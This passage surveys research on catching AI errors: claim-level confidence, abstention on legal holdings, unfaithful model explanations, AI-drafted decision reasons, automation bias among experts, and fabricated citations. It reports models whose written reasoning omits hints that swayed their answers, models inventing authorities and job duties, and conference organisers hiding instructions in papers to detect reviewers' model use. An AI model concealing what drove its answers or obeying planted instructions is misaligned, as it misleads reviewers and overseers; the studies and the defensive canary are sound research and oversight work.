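A brief or a safety analysis has many claims of different quality, so a single confidence score for the whole document isn't much use. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to break its answer into separate claims, give each a confidence score, and leave out those below a threshold. The training did more to make the claims accurate than to identify the wrong ones. Before any filtering, 66% of the claims in its biographies were correct, compared with 46% for the original model. But calibration error on the biographies rose from 0.12 to 0.19, and on three sets of long answers the AUROC, which measures how well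 the confidence scores separate correct claims from wrong ones, was only about 0.67.

### When the right authority is missing

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) is the test closest to legal drafting. American judges often follow a citation with a short note in brackets on what the cited case held. In CaseHOLD, an existing dataset, that note is blank and the model must choose the right holding from five real ones. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings applies, to all 5,314 test items. In 1,670 of them, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none" the right answer. The situation is much the same when a legal research tool's search misses the relevant case.

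Demir tested six ordinary generative models and four *decision models*, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table gives accuracy on the original five-option questions, then two error rates from the version with the sixth option. A wrong pick means the model chose a holding when none was correct, and a needless abstention means it chose "none" when the correct holding was listed.

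| Model | Type | Accuracy, original questions | Wrong picks | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
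| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the items with no correct holding. Jev, the most cautious decision model, did so in 30%, but it also refused about one in four items that it could have answered. Accuracy on the original questions poorly predicts this behaviour. Gemini and pplx-decider were nearly equally accurate on those questions, but pplx-decider chose a wrong holding far more often when the correct one was removed.

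The advantage of decision models is that a user can set how high the probability of "none" must be before the system abstains. The results don't show that these models are better in general. At the same rate of needless abstention, pplx-decider recognised 57.7% of the items with no correct holding and Gemini 62.2%. The decision model cost about a fiftieth as much, which matters to someone with thousands of citations to check.

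All the generative models ran at their lowest non-zero reasoning setting, except GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting. Most were also their makers' smaller, cheaper models. Demir cites evidence that more reasoning doesn't reliably help models abstain, but didn't test this, so the 38% to 86% range may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026 at their highest reasoning settings. Recognising famous cases seems to have mattered less. Gemini could pick the right holding from the citation alone about three times in four, but replacing all case names and citations with fictitious ones lowered the ten models' accuracy by at most 5.7 points.

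### What a second model adds

Demir scores a system by its cost:

*k* × wrong citations + reviews

Here, a review is an item that the system sends to a person even though the correct holding was available. One wrong citation counts as much as *k* reviews. Nobody has measured *k* for legal work, and it presumably differs between a first draft and an appeal brief.

The simplest way to combine two models is to accept an answer only if both choose it and send everything else to a person. Demir reports results for this method on 3,720 items. Gemini alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of them and sent 3.0% to needless review. Requiring pplx-decider to agree cut wrong citations to 9.4% but raised needless reviews to 12.7%. If a wrong citation counts as *k* times as bad as a needless review, then with *k* = 5 the weighted error total per 100 items falls from 95.0 (5 × 18.4 + 3.0) to 59.7 (5 × 9.4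 + 12.7). The two systems break even at a *k* of about 1.1, so the second model is worth adding if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than a needless review. With *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of all items to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the combined system performs. The rule doesn't count the time people spend reviewing items where the correct holding really was missing. Demir also chose to remove the correct holding from 31% of items. If it is missing less often in practice, a second model will prevent fewer wrong citations for each needless review. Authorities can also be unsuitable for reasons the test doesn't cover, such as having been overruled by a later court.

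In a pilot on 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna gave each answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. It chose a holding in 60% of the items with no correct holding, and its average confidence in those choices was 91%. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Even so, rejecting every answer below 90% confidence reduced the wrong choices about as much as letting a decision model veto them. Confidence scores that are far too high can still rank answers usefully, but someone has to find the right cut-off using questions whose answers are already known.

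### Sending doubtful claims to a person first

When stated confidences are usable, a reviewer can check the least certain claims first. In the earlier draft of 100 claims, checking the 40 stated at 70% confidence would find 14 of the 26 errors, a few more than the 10 or so that checking 40 at random would find. If the confidences were well calibrated, the reviewer could also estimate how many errors remain. The other 60 claims have a stated confidence of 95%, which implies about 3 errors, but they contain 12, four times as many.

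*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how many more errors a reviewer would catch by checking a model's least trusted answers first, using three small open models and about 6,100 questions on company accounts. One method ranked answers by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it was true. For Qwen3-8B, checking the lowest-ranked 20% of answers caught 37% of all errors, compared with 20% for a random selection. Ranking with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read the model's internal activity while it writes, caught 45%. However, a probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services don't have, and one trained on one set of financial questions worked noticeably worse on another.

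Reviewers also can't always fix the errors they find. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, built a test with 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed review of 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by risk together with severity and ease of repair caught almost the same number of wrong answers. But the combined ranking found about 102 errors that a reviewer could correct from the available evidence, compared with about 43 for risk alone. It did so by favouring wrong numbers, which a reviewer can replace from a table. In a breakdown of one run, it selected no answers that overstated the scope of their evidence. That seems poorly suited to court briefs, because misreported rulings are among the errors that a legal reviewer most needs to find. A lawyer can also fix an overstated claim by deleting it, which the test doesn't count as a correction.

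Ranking by confidence fails most clearly on errors the model makes with high confidence. Wang asked each question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. When reviewers could check 20% of answers, ranking them by asking Llama-3.1-8B whether its own answers were true caught just 7% of its confident errors, because it sent reviewers to answers that looked doubtful. Random checking would have caught 20%. The probe did better but caught only 26%.

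Models can be confidently wrong even about facts they have learned. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) finds that models sometimes give a false answer with high certainty although they can answer the same question correctly under other prompts, and that the same false answers recur across settings. *HACK* (2025) also finds these errors in larger and instruction-tuned models. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the task. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), small models' confidence on one hard multilingual test was almost useless for identifying the answers that a larger model would correct, and even their most confident answers had high error rates.

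A reviewer who checks only the doubtful claims cannot discover that the confident ones are wrong more often than their stated confidence implies. Checking a few of the confident claims at random would help. In the 100-claim draft, a random ten of the 60 claims stated at 95% confidence would contain two errors on average, while the stated confidence implies half an error. Finding two errors would be a good reason to check the other fifty.

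## Whether written reasons show how a conclusion was reached

A reviewer who can't rely on a model's stated confidence can still read the reasons given for a conclusion. Courts, tribunals and government departments often have to give reasons for their decisions, and some decision-makers now let language models draft those reasons. How useful such reasons are depends on what the reader needs to learn.

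### Why decisions come with reasons

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court ruling on an arbitrator's award, Judge Martin Sheehan explains why decision-makers give reasons. Reasons let the parties see that the decision-maker examined the relevant points, help the losing side decide whether to appeal, and give a higher court something to test. Sheehan also quotes an appeal ruling on their value to the writer: people who judge often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.

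Some of these purposes require only sound reasons, whoever wrote them, but others require the decision-maker's own reasons. Sheehan quotes the legal scholar Richard Re, who holds that the issue is partly whether the deciding court has justified its own decision, and that an outside commentator's justification cannot replace the court's. Canada's Federal Court takes a similar approach to officials' decisions. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* reports that when a visa officer gave inadequate reasons for refusing a student, the court sent the case back and would not accept arguments from the minister's lawyer as a substitute for the officer's reasons.

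### Supporting a conclusion and reporting its cause

A written reason can support a decision without being what caused it. Suppose an officer refuses a visa and writes that the applicant has too little money. That may be true and a lawful ground for refusal, but if the officer would have approved someone with the same bank balance and a different passport, the applicant's nationality caused the refusal.

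A language model's explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that needs no access to the model's internals. The researcher asks for a decision and an explanation, adds one factor to the prompt, and asks again. A faithful explanation mentions the new factor if it changed the decision, and doesn't give it as a reason if the decision stayed the same.

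Ordinary marking can't replace such a test. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist verifies what an explanation states, but a model can give a correct and complete answer with reasons that played no part in producing it.

### Experiments with hints

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added misleading cues to reasoning questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned the cues.

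Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write out their working at length before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, gave two of them six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its working 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer than working that mentioned it, so long working is not necessarily complete.

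Young tested 12 open models with the same kinds of hint, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The hints presented a particular option as a professor's preference, as the model's own earlier choice, or as a leaked answer. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Someone who receives a refusal letter sees only the final text, not the working behind it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compares models' working with their final text in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option that a hint favoured. Young does this by searching for words that point to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

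| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working and final answer | 32.4% |
| Working only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About two-thirds of the final answers didn't mention the hint. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of acknowledging hints in its working, but in 92.5% of its cases the hint appeared only there. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 final answers.

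A word search is a crude measure because it misses paraphrases, and because reasoning that runs to thousands of words is more likely than a short answer to contain a word like "source" by chance. The classification method also matters. Young reports that three ways of classifying almost the same cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Case files don't usually contain planted hints, but a drafter supplies something similar by telling a model which side should win, as the lawyer in the Lexos suit did. These results give a reader little reason to expect the finished text to reveal that instruction.

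### Removing the evidence that a model cites

Another kind of experiment deletes a cited fact and checks whether the answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) did this with medical questions and found that only 19.2% of the 156 symptoms that models cited affected the answer. Among the reported categories, anatomical findings had the highest rate, at 31.8%. In one case, the model cited the patient's unusual physical features and the mother's substance use, but neither affected its answer, while heart abnormalities, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder) and an underactive parathyroid gland did.

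These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. If two findings each point to the same diagnosis, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model used both. A careful doctor would fail the test in the same way. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which similarly masked reasoning steps in commercial models, treats its results as likely evidence of unfaithfulness, not proof. When people rated the explanations in that study, physicians distinguished between the models to some extent, while lay readers rated all the explanations about equally good.

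Reasons can also influence a model's conclusion if it writes them first. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that three models changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices when asked to give a rationale before answering, though a changed answer isn't necessarily a better one. The reasons can't influence the decision if an official makes it first and then asks a model to write them.

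### Whether explanations help readers catch wrong answers

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped readers notice that an answer was wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from professionals. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own.

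Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases, a physician had started with the right answer and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported it.

These numbers are small, and physicians already partly persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to see support in the sources. The study therefore can't establish that the sources changed their minds. It does show that source tracing has a limit, because a passage can appear to support a wrong answer even to physicians who have examined the sources. Apparent support was still informative on average, since the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source,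 compared with 65.8% of the others.

Explanations helped more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When participants saw only the model's answers, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. Adding the model's explanations raised these figures to 89.2% and 47.5%, a larger improvement than human experts' explanations produced.

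*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations helped only when the advice was right. They raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The type of task may explain the difference. An LSAT question generally contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text, whereas a dermatologist has to rely on medical knowledge that isn't in the question.

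Explanations can also mislead models that act as reviewers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) asked 14 models to grade answers with and without explanations. A plain, plausible explanation made them about 13 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer. Deliberately persuasive text had no greater effect on average, so an explanation can mislead even when nobody intends it to.

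### A refusal based on invented job duties

In February 2026 Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist working at McMaster University. The refusal letter stated that Adé's duties didn't match the Canadian work experience claimed in the application. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that the duties in the letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels. Adé, who has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, had never done such work or claimed to.

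The letter disclosed that the department had used generative AI in reviewing the application. haroldbasset's Slashdot post *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the Toronto Star as reporting that the letter also said an officer had verified all generated content and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. Adé found the error by reading the letter. Adé's lawyer asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file.

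The published accounts don't establish what the officer had read. IRCC's February briefing note, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), rules out using generative AI to support decisions on applications but lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses. If the officer relied on a false summary, the letter accurately reported the reason for refusal, but that reason was false. If the officer refused for some other reason and a tool supplied the duties afterwards, the letter contained false information and also misreported the officer's reason. Adé could challenge the letter in either case because it made a specific claim about Adé's own life.

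The mistake might have gone unnoticed in a vaguer letter. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Cassandra Fultz of the firm DF Immigration describes routine refusals that state only that the purpose of a trip "is not consistent with a temporary stay", which an applicant has no way to check. According to an updated version of IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025), the department has sent the officer's notes with most refusals of permanent residence since May 2026. The notes should expose more factual errors, but applicants will find it much harder to tell whether anyone weighed the facts that were correct.

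### Whether it matters who wrote the reasons

The arbitrator's award in the ARIHQ case raised this question. A care provider claimed about $1.2 million, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had missed a deadline in a negotiated agreement. The arbitrator's own legal analysis relied on one article, three court rulings and one arbitration decision. Nobody could find the article, and the other four didn't exist as cited. The reference numbers of the three court rulings led to unrelated cases.

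Sheehan set the award aside because the arbitrator had delegated a task that the parties had entrusted to the arbitrator personally. Sheehan did not find the outcome unlawful. An appeal court had already upheld a contractual notice deadline in a construction case, so a competent lawyer might have defended the same result with real authorities. Ziegler and Cyr (2026), in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*, call the judgment the first Canadian ruling on a decision-maker's own use of AI.

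The invented authorities are good evidence that a model drafted the analysis, but weaker evidence that it chose the outcome, because the arbitrator could have decided that the claim was late and then asked for supporting text. Sheehan argues, in effect, that writing the reasons is part of deciding, and that a closer look at real cases might have changed the arbitrator's mind. An invented authority also does not always mean that a model was used. After the phantom quotation in the Canadian refugee case, a spokesperson told Mach that the tribunal directs its members not to use AI when writing decisions.

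Those who care less about authorship argue that readers can judge an argument on its merits. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up*, a blog post on the ruling, suggests that models could help officials give clearer and better-justified reasons than they would alone, but warns that a lazy official might let the model decide. People's stated reasons are also an unreliable record of their thinking. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which sympathy seemed to sway judges, though none mentioned it in their reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites evidence that people give convincing reasons for choices they didn't make after an experimenter secretly switches the outcome.

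The opposing argument is that a model can write fluent reasons for whatever conclusion it is given, so the reasons can't show that anyone weighed the alternatives. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, argues against any use of AI in writing reasons. Humans also rationalise, which makes a judge's reasons less valuable as a record of the judge's thinking. This only partly answers the objection, because a model's text still doesn't record anyone's thinking.

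The merits argument works well for questions of law, because a court can read the statute and the cases and decide whether a contractual deadline binds the parties, whoever drafted the analysis. It works much less well for matters of judgement, such as whether a witness was credible or whether a visitor will go home. Reviewers often defer to the original decision-maker on these because that person considered the evidence, so they need some sign that the person did so. This need is even greater in arbitration, because a Quebec court can't re-examine the merits of an award.

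Courts can sometimes tell from the reasons that an official ignored the evidence. Law360 Canada reports that in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a judge set aside a refusal processed with the help of software because the decision-maker had not engaged with the applicants' detailed evidence, not because software was used. This check is weaker when a language model drafts the reasons, since the model can mention every document in the file even if no one has considered them.

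People who want to appeal or reapply also need to know the real reason for the decision. If nationality was the cause, the visa applicant with too little money could save more, apply again and be refused again. When a decision shows signs of AI drafting, Administrative Law Matters suggests that courts could make decision-makers explain how they used the model and hand over their prompts. If a decision-maker had asked the model for reasons to dismiss a claim, the prompt would at least show that someone had chosen the outcome before the model wrote the reasons.

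## What human experts catch and miss

Institutions that receive AI-drafted documents usually count on a qualified person to find the errors, whether or not the reasons stated in the documents are the real ones. The share of errors this person finds is the detection rate, *d*, in the formula for surviving errors. The most direct way to measure *d* is to plant errors in a draft, ask professionals to review it as they normally would, and count how many of the planted errors they fix.

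### Planted errors in drafts

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary care physicians would catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. They read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission.

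epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. If that range covers the four errors, the detection rate for each was between 25% and 35%. At 30%, a document with three errors would still have about two after review. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits at all, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

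Twenty people and four errors are too few to give a precise rate. The study also didn't compare AI drafts with replies drafted by a human colleague, so we don't know how much of the problem is specific to AI. In practice, clinicians may ignore many drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of theirs. That limits the harm, but only if the drafts they use are no worse than the ones they discard.

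The detection rate was even lower in a test of scientific peer review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. Peer reviewers also have to judge a paper's originality and importance, so they may read less closely for errors than someone who has to approve a message. Comparable trials with lawyers or auditors are hard to find, and most of the controlled evidence comes from medicine.

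### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own knowledge or the evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes the bias to how people divide their attention. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes between two results of the bias, following wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

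Experts accepted computer errors before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

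Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group given flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The second group received flawed recommendations in only half its cases, so if the whole loss came from those cases, the adjusted difference in their reasoning scores was about 28 points.

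This is good evidence that wrong advice misleads physicians who are free to ignore it. However, nobody in the trial worked without the model, so we can't tell from the results whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. Real tools are also unlikely to be wrong half the time on such cases.

When advice is rarely wrong, the overall harm can look tiny. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested pathologists with an AI system that reads tissue images. The pathologists lost accuracy in 32 of the 5,264 observations with AI help (0.6%), and only 12 met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. But the system was wrong in only 120 observations, so about one in ten of its wrong predictions caused such harm. That rate is a better measure of how well the pathologists checked the system.

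### Starting from someone else's answer

*Anchoring* means staying too close to the first answer one sees. A person who edits a finished draft starts from its wording, structure and selection of points. Anchoring could explain the unedited messages in Biro's experiment, but so could haste or trust in the software.

Researchers can separate anchoring from these other causes by varying when the advice appears. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some physicians used the model for a first opinion and others for a second. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, so seeing the model's answer first didn't cancel its benefit, at least for diagnosis. Editing a long document may be different, because the reviewer often has no separate answer to compare the document with.

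Forming an answer before seeing the model's only partly protects experts from its errors. The dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues formed their own answers first, but still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong.

### Fluent and long text

Readers may also take fluent writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject. This is the most common explanation for why reviewers miss errors in AI-drafted text, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

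The nearest evidence on whether experts miss more errors in polished text concerns length and citations. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, another machine-learning conference, in which evaluators gave higher quality ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised people's trust in a model's answers even when the citations were random, though the participants weren't experts and only reported their trust. These results show that people respond to surface features. A direct test would require giving one group of experts a polished text and another group a clumsy version with the same errors.

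### Time pressure

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* says that heavy workloads, complex tasks and tight deadlines make automation bias more likely. Reviewers at scientific conferences face all three. Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that reviewers at language-technology conferences often have to assess many papers on unfamiliar topics within a few weeks. If a review is late, the organisers may reject the reviewer's own submission.

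Some of these reviewers would very likely find more errors with more time. How many more is unknown, because none of the experiments described here both varied the time available and counted the planted errors found. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but also took longer, so the higher scores can't be credited to the model or the extra time alone.

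### What has been left out

Source tracing can't reveal what a draft leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find an omission in a legal draft is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. A New York judge, for example, complained that AI-generated filings omit binding decisions of the state's appeals courts.

That argument is slightly too strong, because a specialist who knows what a document should contain can notice a gap without redoing all the work, as the safety analysts did with the Idaho reactor chapter. A checklist can help in the same way. But both work best when the missing item is something every document of that type should include, and much less well when it is an unusual fact from a patient's history or an asylum interview.

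Software has trouble with omissions too. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no system found were all omissions. The evidence on human reviewers is weaker. The narrow range in Biro's results suggests that physicians missed omissions about as often as false statements, but there were only four errors in total.

### When a model's help improves expert decisions

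A reviewer can also fail by rejecting good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where the model was right. Even so, 37 of the 46 physicians became more accurate.

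The benefit depends on how often the expert and the model make different mistakes, and on what the expert does when they disagree. Let *u* be the share of cases where the expert is wrong and the model is right, and *v* the share where the expert is right and the model is wrong. If the expert adopts right advice at rate *a* and resists wrong advice at rate *s*, then

change in accuracy ≈ *u* × *a* − *v* × (1 − *s*)

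In the dermatology study, *u* was 171 of 736 decisions (23.2%) and *v* was 48 of 736 (6.5%). The physicians adopted right advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. The formula gives a gain of 12.6 points. (The actual gain was 11.8 points, because six answers went from right to wrong although the model was right.)

The physicians gained mainly because the model was right much more often than wrong when the two disagreed. If they had still accepted correct advice and resisted wrong advice at the same rates, the advice would have done net harm had the model been wrong more than about 1.8 times as often as it was right in those disagreements. This could easily happen when a general-purpose model drafts a document about a specialist's own facility or patient, which the specialist knows better than the model does. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers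 without help, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

### The ICML 2026 experiment

Reviewers also use language models. The ICML 2026 conference had two policies on this. The conservative policy banned them. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

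Kim and colleagues randomised both papers and reviewers. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved a random tenth (1,686) to the conservative policy and compared them with the rest. Separately, they assigned 1,008 willing reviewers to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one, and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. The table gives the results for papers.

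| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Average quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The permissive policy made reviews about 7% longer and had almost no effect on scores or decisions. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing of each paper, rated the quality of the reviews. Adjusting for length removed about half of the small difference in ratings. Among reviews of the same paper, permissive reviews were 199 characters longer but no better rated.

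In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had broken it by using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking the model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or unclear rules.

The organisers caught far fewer violations. They hid instructions in the papers that told any model reading the file to include two phrases in its output. Those phrases appeared in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the ban.

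Non-compliance weakened the comparison, but it was still useful because 91.5% of permissive-policy reviewers in the survey reported using a model. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence that the choice between these two policies made little difference to which papers were accepted. It didn't test whether models help reviewers find errors, because nobody planted any. Among reviewers who used models, 83.7% said they had checked the output very or extremely carefully. That is hard to trust after Biro's experiment, in which most physicians called the drafts safe and most missed the errors.

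### Fabricated references that passed peer review

A journal queried a paper by Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, because an AI tool had inserted a fabricated source. According to Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, this led Topaz to investigate how often such references get through. Topaz and colleagues published their findings in *Fabricated citations*, a research letter in *The Lancet*, in May 2026.

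CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a software audit of 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The software compared each reference with the database record for its identifier and, if the titles didn't match, searched four databases for the cited title. Among 97.1 million verified references, it found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 890.

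The share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports a twelvefold rise, but in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Review articles, which doctors often use to keep up with a subject, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

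These numbers could be too high or too low. The software's precision was 91%, so a few hundred of the 4,046 references may not be fabricated. But Practical Neurology notes that the researchers left out references without PubMed identifiers and didn't estimate how many fabrications the software missed. The researchers also couldn't determine what caused the fabrications. Language models are a likely cause given the timing, but paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) also invent references.

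Mistakes in checking can badly distort audits of fabricated references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own earlier estimate of the rate of fabricated references in surveys of AI research from 17% to about 0.14%, after a new check of the surveys' source files.

The Lancet audit counts only what got through review, so it can't show what share reviewers caught. Sakai and colleagues come closer by comparing papers before and after review. They confirmed nonexistent references in 295 of 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences. The share rose from 0.28% of papers in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Their software flagged at least one suspicious reference in 24% to 30% of the public submissions from 2025, compared with 18% of the papers published that year. Review seems to filter out some of these papers, but only one flagged paper in ten had a nonexistent reference,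 and reviewers may have rejected the others for unrelated weaknesses.

Assigning several reviewers to a paper doesn't reliably catch fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated references that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, although authors may have added some of the references after review.

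Reviewers probably miss fabricated references because they don't look them up. Topaz and colleagues cite evidence that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error, which suggests that few reviewers check references at all. Spot checks wouldn't help much. The papers that Sakai and colleagues studied had a median of 39 references, and about two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious ones. If one of 39 references is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 13% chance of finding it.

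### Experience, training and warnings

Experience helps, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
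|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

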